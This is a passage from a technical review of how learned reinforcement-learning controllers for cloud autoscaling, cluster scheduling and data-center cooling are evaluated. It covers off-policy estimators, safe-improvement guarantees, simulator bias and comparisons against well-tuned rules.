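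The learned policy did well despite this. It used the log to predict each machine's response time from the current load, then picked the faster machine. A log can therefore be good enough for training a useful controller but not for ranking it reliably against others.

On the third system, a Redis cache, even training failed. Large items were requested twice as often as small ones but took up four times the space. The learned policy kept the large items and had a hit rate of 48.7%, barely above the 48.5% for random eviction. A hand-written rule that divided request frequency by item size reached 58.9%.

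### Weighting whole sequences

To allow for effects on later states, the weight has to cover every decision that led to them. For logged sequences of H decisions, the estimate is the average of

(ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_H) × Σ_t γ^(t−1) r_t.

If the incumbent adds a server with probability 0.1 at each decision and the candidate always adds one, the chance that 20 consecutive decisions match is one in 10²⁰. With a 15-second step, 20 decisions take five minutes, and a day contains 288 such windows. The average wait for a single match would be about 950 trillion years, and the estimate would then weight that one record by 10²⁰. Lecuyer and colleagues note that a random load balancer will almost never pick the same server twenty times in a row, so its log can't be used to learn what happens to a server that gets all the traffic. They suggest randomizing each server's share of the next several requests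 instead, which would put long stretches of uneven traffic into the log.

A better version weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, because later decisions cannot have affected it. The improvement is limited because later rewards are still estimated from very few sequences. With 1,000 logged sequences, about 100 contribute to the estimate of the first reward, about ten to the second and about one to the third.

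Small revisions of the incumbent are much easier to evaluate. If the candidate adds a server with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the weight for each decision is 2 when the incumbent added a server and 0.89 when it did not. A common rule of thumb divides the number of sequences by the average squared weight of a sequence. By that rule, 1,000 sequences of 20 decisions are worth about 120 sequences from the candidate. But an operator usually wants a learned controller because it behaves very differently from the incumbent.

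The doubly robust estimator reduces the variance by combining the weights with a model. For a single decision it is

V_DR = V̂(s) + ρ × (r − R̂(s, a)),

where R̂(s, a) is the model's prediction of the reward and V̂(s) is that prediction averaged over the candidate's choices. In the example above, say the model predicts 200 milliseconds after adding a server, while the real average is 210. With 100 matches among the 1,000 records, the estimate is 200 + 100 × 10 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 210. With 110 matches it is 211, compared with 231 from plain weighting. The weights now multiply only the model's error of 10 milliseconds, so luck matters less. If the probabilities are right, they correct a bad model. If the model is right, its errors average out to zero and wrong probabilities do little harm. That is why the estimator is called doubly robust.

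Jiang and Li extended it to sequences by working backwards from the last decision:

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × (r_t + γV_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)), with V_{H+1} = 0.

Q̂ is the model's estimate of the discounted return after an action. The formula is unbiased if neither the candidate nor the model was fitted to the records used for the estimate. But Jiang and Li also prove that its variance can remain large even with a perfect Q̂ if rewards or next states are random, and web traffic is random. In some settings, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance without further assumptions.

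Later work made such assumptions. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) replaces the product of weights with a ratio of how often the candidate and the incumbent visit each state. This ratio does not grow rapidly as sequences get longer, but it has to be estimated. The method also assumes that the recorded state contains everything that affects the future and that the incumbent has visited the states that matter to the candidate.

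Researchers have since applied doubly robust methods to networked systems, but not to live ones. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) uses them to choose network settings, accounting for how one node's setting affects its neighbors. The tests used a simulated ring of 24 nodes and replays built from recorded data, in which a model generated the results of every setting that nobody had tried. Such tests can check the statistical method, but not whether the model resembles a real network.

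### Bias in replayed traces

Engineers often replay a trace instead of using weights. They feed recorded demand or job times into a simulator and let the candidate controller make the decisions. This assumes the recording would have been the same under the candidate. But a slow website can receive fewer requests, as in IBM's closed-loop tests, so replaying its traffic would understate the demand faced by a controller that made the site faster.

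*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the bias with video streaming, where an algorithm chooses the picture quality of each short piece of video. Simulators usually replay recorded download speeds, but connections take time to reach full speed, so an algorithm that requests small files records lower speeds on the same network. When the team replayed one algorithm's traces to predict another's behavior, the predictions looked more like the behavior of the algorithm that had made the recording.

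CausalSim separates what the controller caused from what it did not. It assumes that

m_t = F(a_t, u_t),

where m_t is the recorded quantity, a_t the action and u_t a hidden condition, such as network capacity, that the controller cannot affect. The method learns both F and u_t from a randomized trial. Because chance decided which controller handled which session, the hidden conditions must have had the same distribution for all controllers. Any systematic difference between their recordings therefore comes from their actions.

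An example with two servers shows how this fills in missing results. Suppose a job's processing time is its hidden size multiplied by a factor for the server. Jobs are assigned at random, so their average size is the same on both servers. If they take two seconds on average on server A and three on server B, then B takes 1.5 times as long as A to process the same job. A job that took four seconds on A would have taken six on B.

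Real systems are more complicated, so CausalSim uses neural networks. One estimates the hidden condition from the action and the recording, and another uses that estimate to predict the next state under a different action. A third predicts from the estimate which controller was in charge. Training moves the estimates toward values from which the third network can do no better than chance.

The team trained the method on more than 230,000 sessions from Puffer, a streaming service that assigns algorithms to viewers at random, and left out sessions that used the algorithm it wanted to predict. The team also simulated a cluster of eight servers with different speeds, where the true answers were known.

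| Error in predicting | CausalSim | Ordinary replay | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time viewers spend waiting for video (range) | 2–28% | 49–68% | 29–187% |
| Job processing time in the simulated cluster (median) | 24.4% | Not applicable | 124.3% |
| Total time per job, including queueing (median) | 27.0% | Not applicable | 467.8% |

Ordinary replay is meaningless for the cluster because it would give each job the same processing time on a fast server as on a slow one.

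Alomar and colleagues then used CausalSim to tune a streaming algorithm that stalled often, and tested the tuned version on real viewers. Ordinary replay predicted that it would stall 34% more than a simpler rival. CausalSim predicted that the rival would stall 58% more than the tuned version, and in the live test the rival stalled 43% more. The 58% and 43% figures come from different periods with different viewers, so their closeness may be partly luck, but only CausalSim correctly predicted which algorithm would stall less.

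An error of around 25% is probably still too large for choosing between two good autoscalers. CausalSim also misranked two streaming algorithms with similar performance. It needs data from a randomized trial of several controllers, so an operator with data from only the incumbent cannot use it. The theorem behind it requires at least as many controllers as the number of actions multiplied by the number of hidden factors. For the autoscaler with five actions, that means at least five controllers, with live traffic randomly divided among them. The neural version may work with fewer, but it has no such theorem.

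The controller must also be unable to affect the hidden condition. Alomar and colleagues give network routing as a case where the controller does affect it, since a new route has a different capacity. The same would happen in a cloud service if slow responses drove customers away for good, because the number of customers would then depend on the controller.

### Guarantees of doing no worse

Even an unbiased estimate can make a bad candidate look good by chance. Three methods aim to limit how often an operator is fooled.

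The algorithm by Thomas and colleagues lets the operator choose a minimum performance, such as the incumbent's, and an acceptable error probability δ. It picks one candidate using a fifth of the data, then uses importance weights to compute a lower bound on that candidate's performance from the other four fifths. If the bound is above the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found". It keeps the test data separate because testing two candidates on the same records can double the chance of accepting a bad one. VMware would likewise have to set aside some of its twin's traces for testing.

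A textbook bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives an idea of how much data this can take. If every weighted result lies between 0 and b, the average of n independent results is within

b × √( ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n )

of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. For single decisions with rewards between 0 and 1 and weights of up to 10, b is 10. At δ = 5%, 1,000 decisions give a margin of 0.43, nearly half the scale. A margin of 0.05 takes about 74,000 decisions, or 13 days of 15-second steps, and more in practice because neighboring steps are not independent.

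Thomas and colleagues used a tighter bound that caps large weights. On Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which a weak car must climb a hill, it allowed a safe improvement after 900 recorded runs. Approximate bounds needed as few as 50 runs in some tests. In experiments that also included advertising data from a large company, the methods wrongly accepted a policy in less than 0.6% of cases, below the permitted 5%.

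The guarantee weakens over repeated rounds. The original paper put the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. At δ = 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. An operator who retrains weekly and wants a 5% limit for the whole year needs a δ of about 0.1% in each round, which requires more data each time.

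*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) applies the caution during training. Its algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the traces for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the candidate copies the incumbent's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated return among those that meet the threshold. For example, if the incumbent removes a server 5% of the time, changes nothing 80% of the time and adds a server 15% of the time, and only removal is rare in the traces, the candidate also removes a server 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, it takes whichever of the other two actions has the higher estimated return.

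In one experiment, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets from a grid of 25 squares and examined the worst 1% of results. Ordinary offline learning improved on the incumbent on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because it relied on estimates for actions that appeared in the data only once or twice. SPIBB's results stayed at or above the incumbent's, with slight exceptions for low thresholds and very small datasets. A neural version of SPIBB also improved on the incumbent in a simulated helicopter task, where ordinary deep Q-learning performed worse than the incumbent.

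The theorem behind SPIBB requires far more data than these experiments used. To ensure with 95% confidence that the candidate loses at most 0.1 on the grid, with γ = 0.95, the formula requires roughly eight million records of an action in a state before the candidate may depart from the incumbent. The experiments on that grid included a threshold of 20. The proof therefore does not cover SPIBB's good results at such thresholds, which are experimental evidence about small problems. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states. An autoscaler that observes six continuous numbers rarely encounters exactly the same state twice, so engineers would have to group similar states, and the result would depend on the grouping.

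SPIBB also needs the incumbent's action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds when these probabilities are estimated from the traces. But if the incumbent is a fixed rule, the traces contain only one action per state, and SPIBB returns the incumbent unchanged.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a finished candidate and decide how much of it to use. The operator sets a limit α on an average loss, such as the share of intervals that miss the SLO. The method then mixes the two policies by capping the candidate's probabilities:

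π_β(a | s) ∝ min( π(a | s), β × π₀(a | s) ).

The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the incumbent adds a server 10% of the time and otherwise does nothing, while the candidate adds one 95% of the time. At β = 0.5, both options get 0.05 before rescaling, so the mixed policy adds a server half the time. The mixed policy matches the incumbent when β is near zero and the candidate when β is large.

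To choose β, the method starts near the incumbent and moves toward the candidate. At each step it weights the logged losses to estimate the loss of the mixed policy, and adds one imaginary record with the worst possible loss. It stops before the total exceeds α. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most α plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one record were different. The exact weights require too much computation, so in practice the method approximates them.

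This limits the loss but does not guarantee that the mixed policy will match the incumbent. If the incumbent misses its SLO in 2% of intervals and α is 5%, the mixed policy may miss it more often and still satisfy the guarantee. Setting α to 2% does not solve the problem, because with 20 misses in 1,000 records, the imaginary record raises the estimate to 21 in 1,001, or 2.1%, which exceeds α, so the method keeps the incumbent.

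Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing training data and on designing sequences that imitate biological molecules, but not on computer systems. In the sequence-design task, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals eventually violated the constraints, while the method kept violations near the chosen limit. Their guarantee assumes that the policy's actions don't affect the distribution of states, but a controller's actions do. The method could therefore have the same error as the Nginx estimate.

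### Drifting demand and unseen states

All three guarantees assume that the future resembles the traces. Thomas and colleagues say openly that theirs is only approximate otherwise. The following made-up figures for missed SLOs show how a change in demand can reverse a comparison:

| Controller | Ordinary intervals | Traffic surges | Average if 5% of intervals are surges | Average if 25% are surges |
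|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 4% | 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Candidate | 2% | 20% | 2.9% | 6.5% |

If surges made up 5% of the traces, the test of Thomas and colleagues would approve this candidate, given enough data. More data from the same period would only increase confidence in the wrong result. Conformal Policy Control has the same weakness because it also relies on an average over the traces. An operator who knows that surges are becoming more common can recalculate the average with their new share, if the log identifies them. SPIBB is less sensitive to this kind of drift because it chooses the best well-tested action separately in each state.

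A change in how the system responds is harder to handle. If a software release doubles the processing each request needs, three servers may no longer cope with a load they handled easily before. The old records still count toward SPIBB's threshold, so the algorithm treats the outdated result as well established. None of the three methods can detect the change from traces collected before the release, so the operator has to stop relying on those traces and collect new ones.

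The methods differ most in states that the traces do not contain. If the traces stop at 400 requests a second and a product launch brings 500, SPIBB has no records for that state and copies the incumbent exactly. Conformal Policy Control still caps the candidate's probabilities, but with a β chosen at lower loads. A candidate approved by the test of Thomas and colleagues follows its own network's output, which the test has not checked at that load. To learn how that candidate behaves there, engineers have to generate the demand themselves.

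## Tests in simulators against well-tuned rules

A simulator is a program that imitates the system under control, so engineers can test any demand, including a product launch larger than anything in the traces. They can run the candidate controller and the rule it would replace on the same hour of traffic, and a failure doesn't affect customers. A digital twin simulates one particular installation, and its operators keep it up to date with readings from the real one. The test result depends on what the simulator leaves out and how well tuned the rule is.

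### What a simulated cluster contains

Simulators of clusters are commonly event-driven. The program keeps a list of future events, ordered by time, and repeats four steps:

1. It jumps to the next event, such as the arrival of a job or the end of a task.
2. It shows the controller the new state, and the controller chooses an action.
3. It works out which waiting jobs now fit on a machine with enough free processor time and memory, and starts them.
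4. It draws a running time for each task it has started, from recorded times or a probability distribution, and adds the end of that task to the list.

A simulator reproduces arrivals, queues and the packing of jobs onto machines. According to Khilji and colleagues, public simulators leave out much of what dominates performance in production. They omit contention, in which jobs on one machine slow each other down, and surges too short for monitoring to detect. They also omit jitter, the small irregular delays before a machine starts a task, and the rare responses that take far longer than the rest. Even rare slow responses can delay many pages. If one internal call in 100 is slow and a web page needs 100 calls, 63% of pages wait for at least one slow call.

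Even ordinary variation in arrivals and processing times can greatly increase response times. A server that needs exactly 0.1 seconds per request and receives eight evenly spaced requests a second always responds in 0.1 seconds. With the same averages but random arrivals and processing times, the queueing formula from the first section gives an average response time of 0.5 seconds. A controller trained in a simulator without this variation would learn to run its servers too close to capacity.

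A simulator can be inaccurate and still rank two controllers correctly. Write J_M(π) for the return of a policy π in the simulator, and e(π) = J_D(π) − J_M(π) for the simulator's error on that policy. Then

J_D(π) − J_D(π₀) = [J_M(π) − J_M(π₀)] + [e(π) − e(π₀)].

A simulator error that affects the candidate and the incumbent equally cancels out when the two are compared. Errors that depend on what the controller does, such as the bias CausalSim found in replayed video traces, can skew the comparison.

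### DeepRM, the Rossi autoscaler and Decima

Two learned controllers from the 2010s became standard examples in this field. In *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) trained DeepRM to pack jobs that need several resources at once. They reported that it performed about as well as the best hand-written rules. In *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning*, Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini (2019) built an autoscaler that changes the number of containers and the resources each one gets, and tested it in simulation and on a prototype. Their simulator includes a threshold rule, but Khilji and colleagues note that the published comparisons used only fixed deployments and other learned variants.

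*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) describes Decima, which schedules data-processing jobs whose stages depend on each other. Decima chooses which stage to run next and how many executors, or worker processes, each job may use. Training took at least 50,000 rounds in a simulator at about 1.5 seconds each, or 21 hours. At one hour per round on a real cluster, it would have taken almost six years.

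The team's simulator imitates Spark, a data-processing system, and includes three effects the team had seen on real machines. The first tasks of a stage run slower than later ones. An executor that moves to another job takes two to three seconds to start. Splitting a job into many parallel tasks slows each of them down. Compared with runs of the same jobs on a real cluster, the simulator's mean error was at most 5% for jobs running alone and 9% for jobs sharing the cluster.

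A side experiment shows how much those three effects matter. On the real cluster, a fair-sharing rule, which divided executors equally among jobs, outperformed one that gave them all to the shortest job. The team then switched off the three effects in the simulator, and the shortest-job rule beat even a tuned version of fair sharing, so an engineer with only the simplified simulator would have chosen the wrong rule. Without the effects, a job given twice as many executors finishes in half the time, so concentrating them on one job wastes none.

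Small errors can cause such a reversal. Suppose a simulator ignores start-up time and predicts that a job will take 100 seconds under scheduler A and 95 under scheduler B. If each new executor takes 2.5 seconds to start, and the job has to wait for one under A and four in succession under B, the real times are 102.5 and 105 seconds. Both predictions are within 10% of the real times, but the simulator ranks the schedulers in the wrong order. Mao and colleagues also warn that a policy trained without the start-up delay would move executors too readily.

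The policy can also exploit the way a simulation ends. If training runs stopped at a predictable time, the scheduler could learn to put off large jobs until then, because it would not be penalized for unfinished work. On a system that never stops, those jobs would wait forever. Mao and colleagues prevented this by ending each run at a random time.

The headline result came from a real cluster of 25 worker machines. Its strongest competitor was a rule that gives job i a share of the executors proportional to

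T_i^α,

where T_i is the job's total work. With two jobs of sizes 1 and 4, α = 0 gives each half, α = 1 gives the small job 20%, and α = −1 gives it 80%. The team tried 41 values of α for every experiment and kept the best, usually about −1. An operator could not tune a rule that well in advance. In 100 experiments with batches of 20 jobs, Decima's average completion time was still 21% lower. With jobs arriving continuously, it was 29% lower than under the same rule, the only one that could keep up with the arrivals.

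### What a tuned rule includes

For an autoscaler, the obvious rule to beat is the Kubernetes formula from the first section, which settles quickly when its readings are up to date. In the earlier example, with a target of 70%, it went from four copies to six. That brings processor use down to 60%, and since ⌈6 × 60 ÷ 70⌉ = 6, the formula then keeps six copies.

The formula alone works poorly when data is late. Suppose four copies are running at 70%, demand doubles, and every reading is one 15-second step old. The right number of copies is now eight. A reading of 140% makes the formula double the count to eight. The next reading is still 140% because it dates from when four copies were running, so the formula doubles the count again, to 16. The count stays at 16 for one more step, then drops to eight. The next reading dates from when 16 copies were running, so the count drops again, to four.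 The number of copies keeps cycling through 4, 4, 8, 16, 16 and 8.

Kubernetes breaks this cycle with its five-minute look-back. The count still rises to 16, but it stays there for about five minutes and then falls to eight. A misleading recommendation of four follows, but the autoscaler ignores it because the look-back still contains recommendations of eight. The operator pays for eight unnecessary copies during those five minutes, and the service stays up. An autoscaler without the look-back is therefore a much weaker baseline when data arrive late, even if it uses the same formula and target.

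### RLScale-Bench

Zhang and colleagues, whose autoscaler served as the example in the first section, compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms with a Kubernetes-style rule in a benchmark called RLScale-Bench. They fitted the simulator to measurements of a demonstration web shop on a small Kubernetes cluster. With x requests a minute per copy, processor use is 5 + 0.7x percent, and 95% of requests finish within

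50 + 0.08 × x^1.5 milliseconds,

with much longer times under overload. At 90 requests per copy this gives 68% and 118 milliseconds, far below the 500-millisecond limit. Neither formula has a term for requests left waiting from an earlier step or for a copy that is still starting. That probably helps a rule that reacts only after load has risen, since a new copy relieves it at once.

Each algorithm trained five times from different random seeds, because chance in training can produce very different policies. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, or about nine days of simulated time, with demand that wandered randomly between 30 and 250 requests a minute. Each resulting policy then controlled the system for one simulated hour under each of six workloads: steady, wave-shaped, wandering, bursty, steadily rising, and suddenly tripling. The table shows averages for the rule and three of the algorithms.

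| Controller | Bursty: cost | Bursty: missed SLOs | Sudden tripling: cost | Sudden tripling: missed SLOs | Wandering: cost | Wandering: missed SLOs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with 70% target | $0.0025 | 30.0 | $0.0021 | 15.0 | $0.0032 | 10.8 |
| PPO | $0.0031 | 13.7 | $0.0030 | 19.1 | $0.0036 | 12.6 |
| SAC | $0.0037 | 8.1 | $0.0039 | 18.9 | $0.0041 | 1.9 |
| DDPG | $0.0011 | 125.0 | $0.0011 | 300.0 | $0.0011 | 791.9 |

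The rule was the cheapest controller on all six workloads, excluding controllers that missed their SLOs far too often. It missed no SLOs on three of the workloads. Learning's strongest result was on bursty traffic, where PPO missed 54% fewer SLOs than the rule at 24% higher cost. Taken at face value, PPO avoided 16.3 missed steps in the hour, so it would be worth the extra money if each missed step costs the operator more than about 1.5% of the hourly server bill. Zhang and colleagues also count the sudden tripling as a success for learning, but by their own figures the rule missed fewer SLOs there than any of the six algorithms.

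DDPG had the lowest cost because it always ran a single copy, so someone who compared only costs would have chosen it. The reward function does not explain this behavior. It subtracts 0.01 per copy and 1.0 per missed SLO, so one overloaded copy scores −1.01 per step, while ten copies that meet the SLO score −0.10. If the penalty for a miss had been below 0.01, however, one overloaded copy would have scored better than two that met the SLO, and the reward function would have encouraged DDPG's behavior.

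Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results of DDPG and TD3 to the form of their output. These two algorithms and SAC produce a number between −1 and 1, which the benchmark sorts into five ranges, one for each action. Moving the output from 0.3 to 0.5 doesn't change the action, so the algorithm often can't tell which direction is better. The other three algorithms choose directly from the five actions, and all of them learned usable policies. SAC worked adequately despite this problem, and longer training might have helped DDPG and TD3.

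TD3's average over seeds hides large differences between its runs. On every workload except the steady one, TD3 missed 60% as many SLOs as DDPG, with a very large spread between seeds. This fits three runs that were stuck at one copy and two that kept nine or ten copies and missed no SLOs, so the average of more than four copies describes none of the five policies.

The benchmark's absolute numbers do not fit its description. An hour has 240 steps, yet DDPG's count of missed steps reaches 988.6. One copy at the stated price of $0.01 per step would cost $2.40 an hour, but the published figure is $0.0011. The costs do seem to be in proportion, since the rule's cost divided by DDPG's roughly matches the two to three copies that the rule ran on average. The missed SLOs cannot be checked in a similar way, so the 54% is less certain than the rule's advantage on cost.

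Zhang and colleagues call their rule calibrated, referring to its 70% target and its limits of one and ten copies. Their description doesn't mention the 10% tolerance or the five-minute look-back. With a look-back, the rule would have kept its extra copies between bursts, which would have cost more but might have prevented some of the 30 misses. The rule's advantage on cost and PPO's advantage on missed SLOs might both have been smaller.

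### Nine predictions made in advance

Khilji and colleagues tested a popular explanation for why production systems do not use learned controllers, namely that real conditions hurt them more than they hurt ordinary rules. The team took DeepRM, the Rossi autoscaler and Decima and exposed each to three disturbances:

- Delayed data: the controllers acted on old readings, ten seconds old in the Rossi tests.
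- Heavier tails: more of the work came in very large pieces. For DeepRM and the Rossi autoscaler, one task in 1,000 took more than 100 times as long as the shortest. For Decima, the mix of jobs shifted toward larger ones.
- Manipulated inputs: small, deliberately chosen changes to what the learned controller observed, while the rule saw the true state.

For each of the nine combinations, the team predicted that the learned controller would do worse than the rule supplied with its code. It pre-registered these predictions by fixing the rule, the measure, the size of the disturbance and the statistical test in a dated document before running any disturbed test. This prevented the team from picking a disturbance that happened to give the answer it wanted. Both controllers then handled the same 30 sets of jobs or stretches of traffic, and the team corrected for the number of tests to keep the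 chance of any false finding at 5%.

The table shows how far each learned controller was ahead of its rule. Negative numbers mean that the rule did better.

| Learned controller and rule | Measure | Undisturbed | Delayed data | Heavier tails | Manipulated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM against Tetris*, a packing rule | Mean slowdown of jobs | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi autoscaler against a threshold rule | Cost | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
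| Decima against a fixed division of executors | Mean completion time | 3.0% better | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that held are weak evidence about the effect of the disturbances, because the Rossi autoscaler was already 85.8 units behind in undisturbed conditions, and the disturbances widened the gap by only about 20 units in one case and 5 in the other. Khilji and colleagues argue that these results, which seem to favor learned controllers, mostly reflect the rules and the way the tests worked.

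The largest gap, 965 cost units, arose because the threshold rule has no protection against late data. It swung between the minimum and maximum number of copies, much like the bare formula in the example above, and load repeatedly reached about three times capacity. The team therefore wrote a second rule that follows the Kubernetes specification, with the 10% tolerance, the five-minute look-back and a 50% target, and repeated the tests:

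| Condition | Rossi's lead over the threshold rule | Rossi's lead over the Kubernetes-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Delayed data | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavier tails | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Manipulated inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

With delayed data, the learned autoscaler's lead fell from 965 to 23. In the other three conditions, the Kubernetes-style rule cost less than the learned autoscaler, but the table also shows that the crude threshold rule cost the least, about 54 units less than the Kubernetes-style rule. Which rule is harder to beat depends on the conditions, so a careful test would include both.

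The remaining 23 units depend on the settings. The team tried targets of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, each with and without the look-back. With delayed data, the Rossi autoscaler stayed ahead of the rule in only three of the eight cases, by at most 62 units. The rule did better at targets of 60% and above, even with delayed data.

Freezing the learned controller also changed how it compared with the threshold rule. The published Rossi autoscaler keeps updating its policy while it runs. When the team froze the policy, its cost in undisturbed conditions roughly tripled, from 204.1 to 608.9. With delayed data, its cost went from 965 units below the threshold rule's to 234 above. An operator who plans to freeze the policy, as VMware's design does, needs the results for the frozen version.

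With delayed data, DeepRM's lead came mostly from the way the test delayed decisions, which left the packing rule doing nothing in 68.6% of the steps. When the team instead let the rule start the first job that fitted, the lead shrank by 63%. DeepRM was still ahead, as it had been without any disturbance.

The manipulated inputs changed DeepRM's preferred action in about 70% of states, but its lead over the packing rule fell only from 24.5 to 23.6. One possible explanation is that many actions are about equally good. The team tested this by training versions of DeepRM with fewer actions to choose from and found no support for it.

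### Decima's 3% and 21%

Khilji and colleagues could not reproduce Decima's published result. The released code includes the simulator but not the setup for the real cluster or the strongest rules from the paper. The best conventional rule in the code's standard evaluation divides the executors among jobs and never reassigns them. Decima's mean completion time was 3.0% lower than that rule's.

The 3.0% does not refute the published 21%, because the rule and the system were both different. Training may also have differed, since Khilji and colleagues trained for 10,000 epochs, whereas Mao and colleagues reported at least 50,000 iterations. If an epoch corresponds to an iteration, the reproduced policy had at most a fifth of the training. For the same reasons, an outsider cannot confirm the 21% from the released code.

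Khilji and colleagues wrote a scheduler they considered stronger, which always works on the job with the least work remaining. Decima beat it in all four conditions. With delayed data, Decima's lead was about 1.8 million time units, compared with 716,396 over the fixed division, so the supposedly stronger scheduler must have done worse than the fixed division. Mao and colleagues had seen something similar on their real cluster, where concentrating on the shortest job wasted executors. The result still favors Decima, but probably less than Khilji and colleagues suggest.

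Decima's success with delayed data also depends on the length of the delay. In the main test, Decima was ahead on all 30 sets of jobs, by 24% to 40%. With a quarter of that delay, the fixed division was ahead on 24 of the 30. The team had committed in advance to reporting any such reversal, and it withdrew its broader claim about Decima and delay. The result for heavier tails is also fragile, because Decima was ahead on only 16 of 30 sets and its positive average came from a few large wins.

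The study covers three controllers, two of which share some authors, and tests them only in the public simulators. Khilji and colleagues argue that this does not matter for their purpose, since a comparison of two policies on the same simulated traffic is valid regardless of what the simulator omits. Such a comparison can show that a published advantage depends on the choice of rule, but not which controller would perform better in production, because leaving out three effects reversed a ranking in Decima's own simulator.

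### Checking cooling actions in a digital twin

Operators can also use a simulator while the controller is running, to check each action before it takes effect. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, describe a platform that does this for data center cooling. Engineers first train several policies in a digital twin and store them. During operation, the platform repeats the following steps:

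1. It reads the sensors and updates the twin to match the current state of the plant.
2. The stored policies each propose an action, for example a fan speed and an air temperature.
3. The twin simulates each proposal. If one would break a limit, the platform replaces it with the nearest action that the twin considers safe.
4. The platform picks the best remaining action, and a human expert may review it.
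5. The action goes to the real plant.

One team built a digital twin of a real data center and calibrated it with historical data. The twin's average error was 0.50% for the return temperature of the chilled water and 1.86% for the cooling plant's total power. In the twin, a policy that controlled fans, air temperature and water temperature used 4.09% less energy than a conventional rule. The policy always kept the air entering the computers between 18 and 27 °C and its humidity between 30% and 60%.

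The abstract mentions validation on a real cooling system, but the saving and the perfect temperature record both come from the twin. The saving is also not much larger than the twin's error. If the twin underestimated the learned policy's power by 1.86% and overestimated the rule's by the same amount, most of the saving would disappear. A long test would partly average out errors that vary from hour to hour, but not a consistent bias. Such a bias is plausible because the learned policy chose lower airflow and colder water than the rule, a combination that may be rare in the historical data.

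The safety check also depends on the twin's accuracy. The team reports the twin's errors for six quantities, but not for the temperature of the air entering the computers, which has the 27 °C limit. If the twin's estimate of that temperature is 1 °C too low, it will approve an action that takes the real inlet air to 28 °C. An operator could allow for this by setting the limit in the twin at 26 °C, but would give up some of the saving.

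### Frozen policies on a small real cluster

*ARGOS* avoids simulator error by running its comparison on real machines, but it uses only three and simulates the movement data. Its controller manages a service that maps where people are moving in a city. The controller adjusts the area covered, the share of location data used and how often the map refreshes, within ranges the client accepts, instead of adding servers.

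The method separates learning from testing more strictly than most. Each policy trains for 2,048 decisions, one per second. The software then saves it, records a digital fingerprint and switches off exploration and learning. Before the test, it checks the fingerprint to confirm that the policy is the one that finished training. The test uses a different load pattern and different random seeds. The operator therefore sees how the exact policy that would go into service performs, which answers the question that came up with the Rossi autoscaler.

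The team compared the frozen policies with three controllers that do not learn. The first always uses the middle of each accepted range. The second is a threshold rule that lowers quality when the machines are under pressure and raises it afterwards. The third uses the best of nine fixed settings for each type of request, which the team chose in advance. The table gives the average reward per decision for one of the two ways of running the service. The ranking was the same for the other.

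| Controller | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Best fixed setting | 0.54 |
| Threshold rule | 0.456 |
| PPO | 0.390 |
| DQN | 0.376 |
| Middle of the range | 0.229 |

A paper that compared its policies only with the middle setting could have reported a gain of around 70%. The learned policies did beat the threshold rule for one type of request, which kept the machines under constant pressure. For those requests, the rule's reward fell to between 0.006 and 0.035, while the learned policies' reward stayed between 0.255 and 0.330. The best fixed setting won for every type of request, but someone has to know the type beforehand and tune a setting for it.

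*ARGOS* also reports trials in which requests came and went over 30 minutes. PPO beat the middle setting in all ten comparisons, and DQN in eight. Violations of the clients' ranges were very rare. But the trials did not include the threshold rule or the best fixed setting, so the results show that the learned policies can run on such a cluster but not that they should replace a good rule.

### What a win in a simulator justifies

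Beating a well-tuned rule in a simulator justifies a cautious trial on the live system. The trial should be more cautious when the candidate's lead is small compared with how wrong the simulator could be about the difference between the two controllers. A 3% lead in a simulator with errors of up to 9% is weak evidence unless there is good reason to think the errors are similar for both controllers. For example, video-streaming controllers trained in emulation fell well short of expectations with real viewers on Puffer.

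An operator learns more when the learned controller loses to the rule than when it wins. The controller has usually trained in the simulator used for the test, so it has had every chance to adapt to it, while the rule was designed elsewhere. If the controller still loses to a rule that an engineer can tune in an afternoon, there is little reason to expect it to do better in production. The exception is when the simulator leaves out what the controller is supposed to be good at handling. For example, a controller that starts new copies of a service early gains no advantage in a simulator where copies start instantly.

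Khilji and colleagues recommend reporting missed SLOs, reconfigurations, overload peaks and the slowest responses separately instead of adding them into one score. Operators can then choose their own weights, and they can see if a candidate made 1,500 reconfigurations, which a combined score could obscure by giving reconfigurations a small weight.

Engineers can also vary the simulator itself, repeating the comparison with start-up times of zero, two and ten seconds, or with readings that are five or 20 seconds old. If the winner changes within the plausible range, as it did for Decima, the next step is to measure the real delay before deciding which controller is better. Such a sweep covers only the conditions engineers thought to try, whereas an adversarial search looks for conditions in which the candidate fails.

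## Worst-case searches and formal proofs

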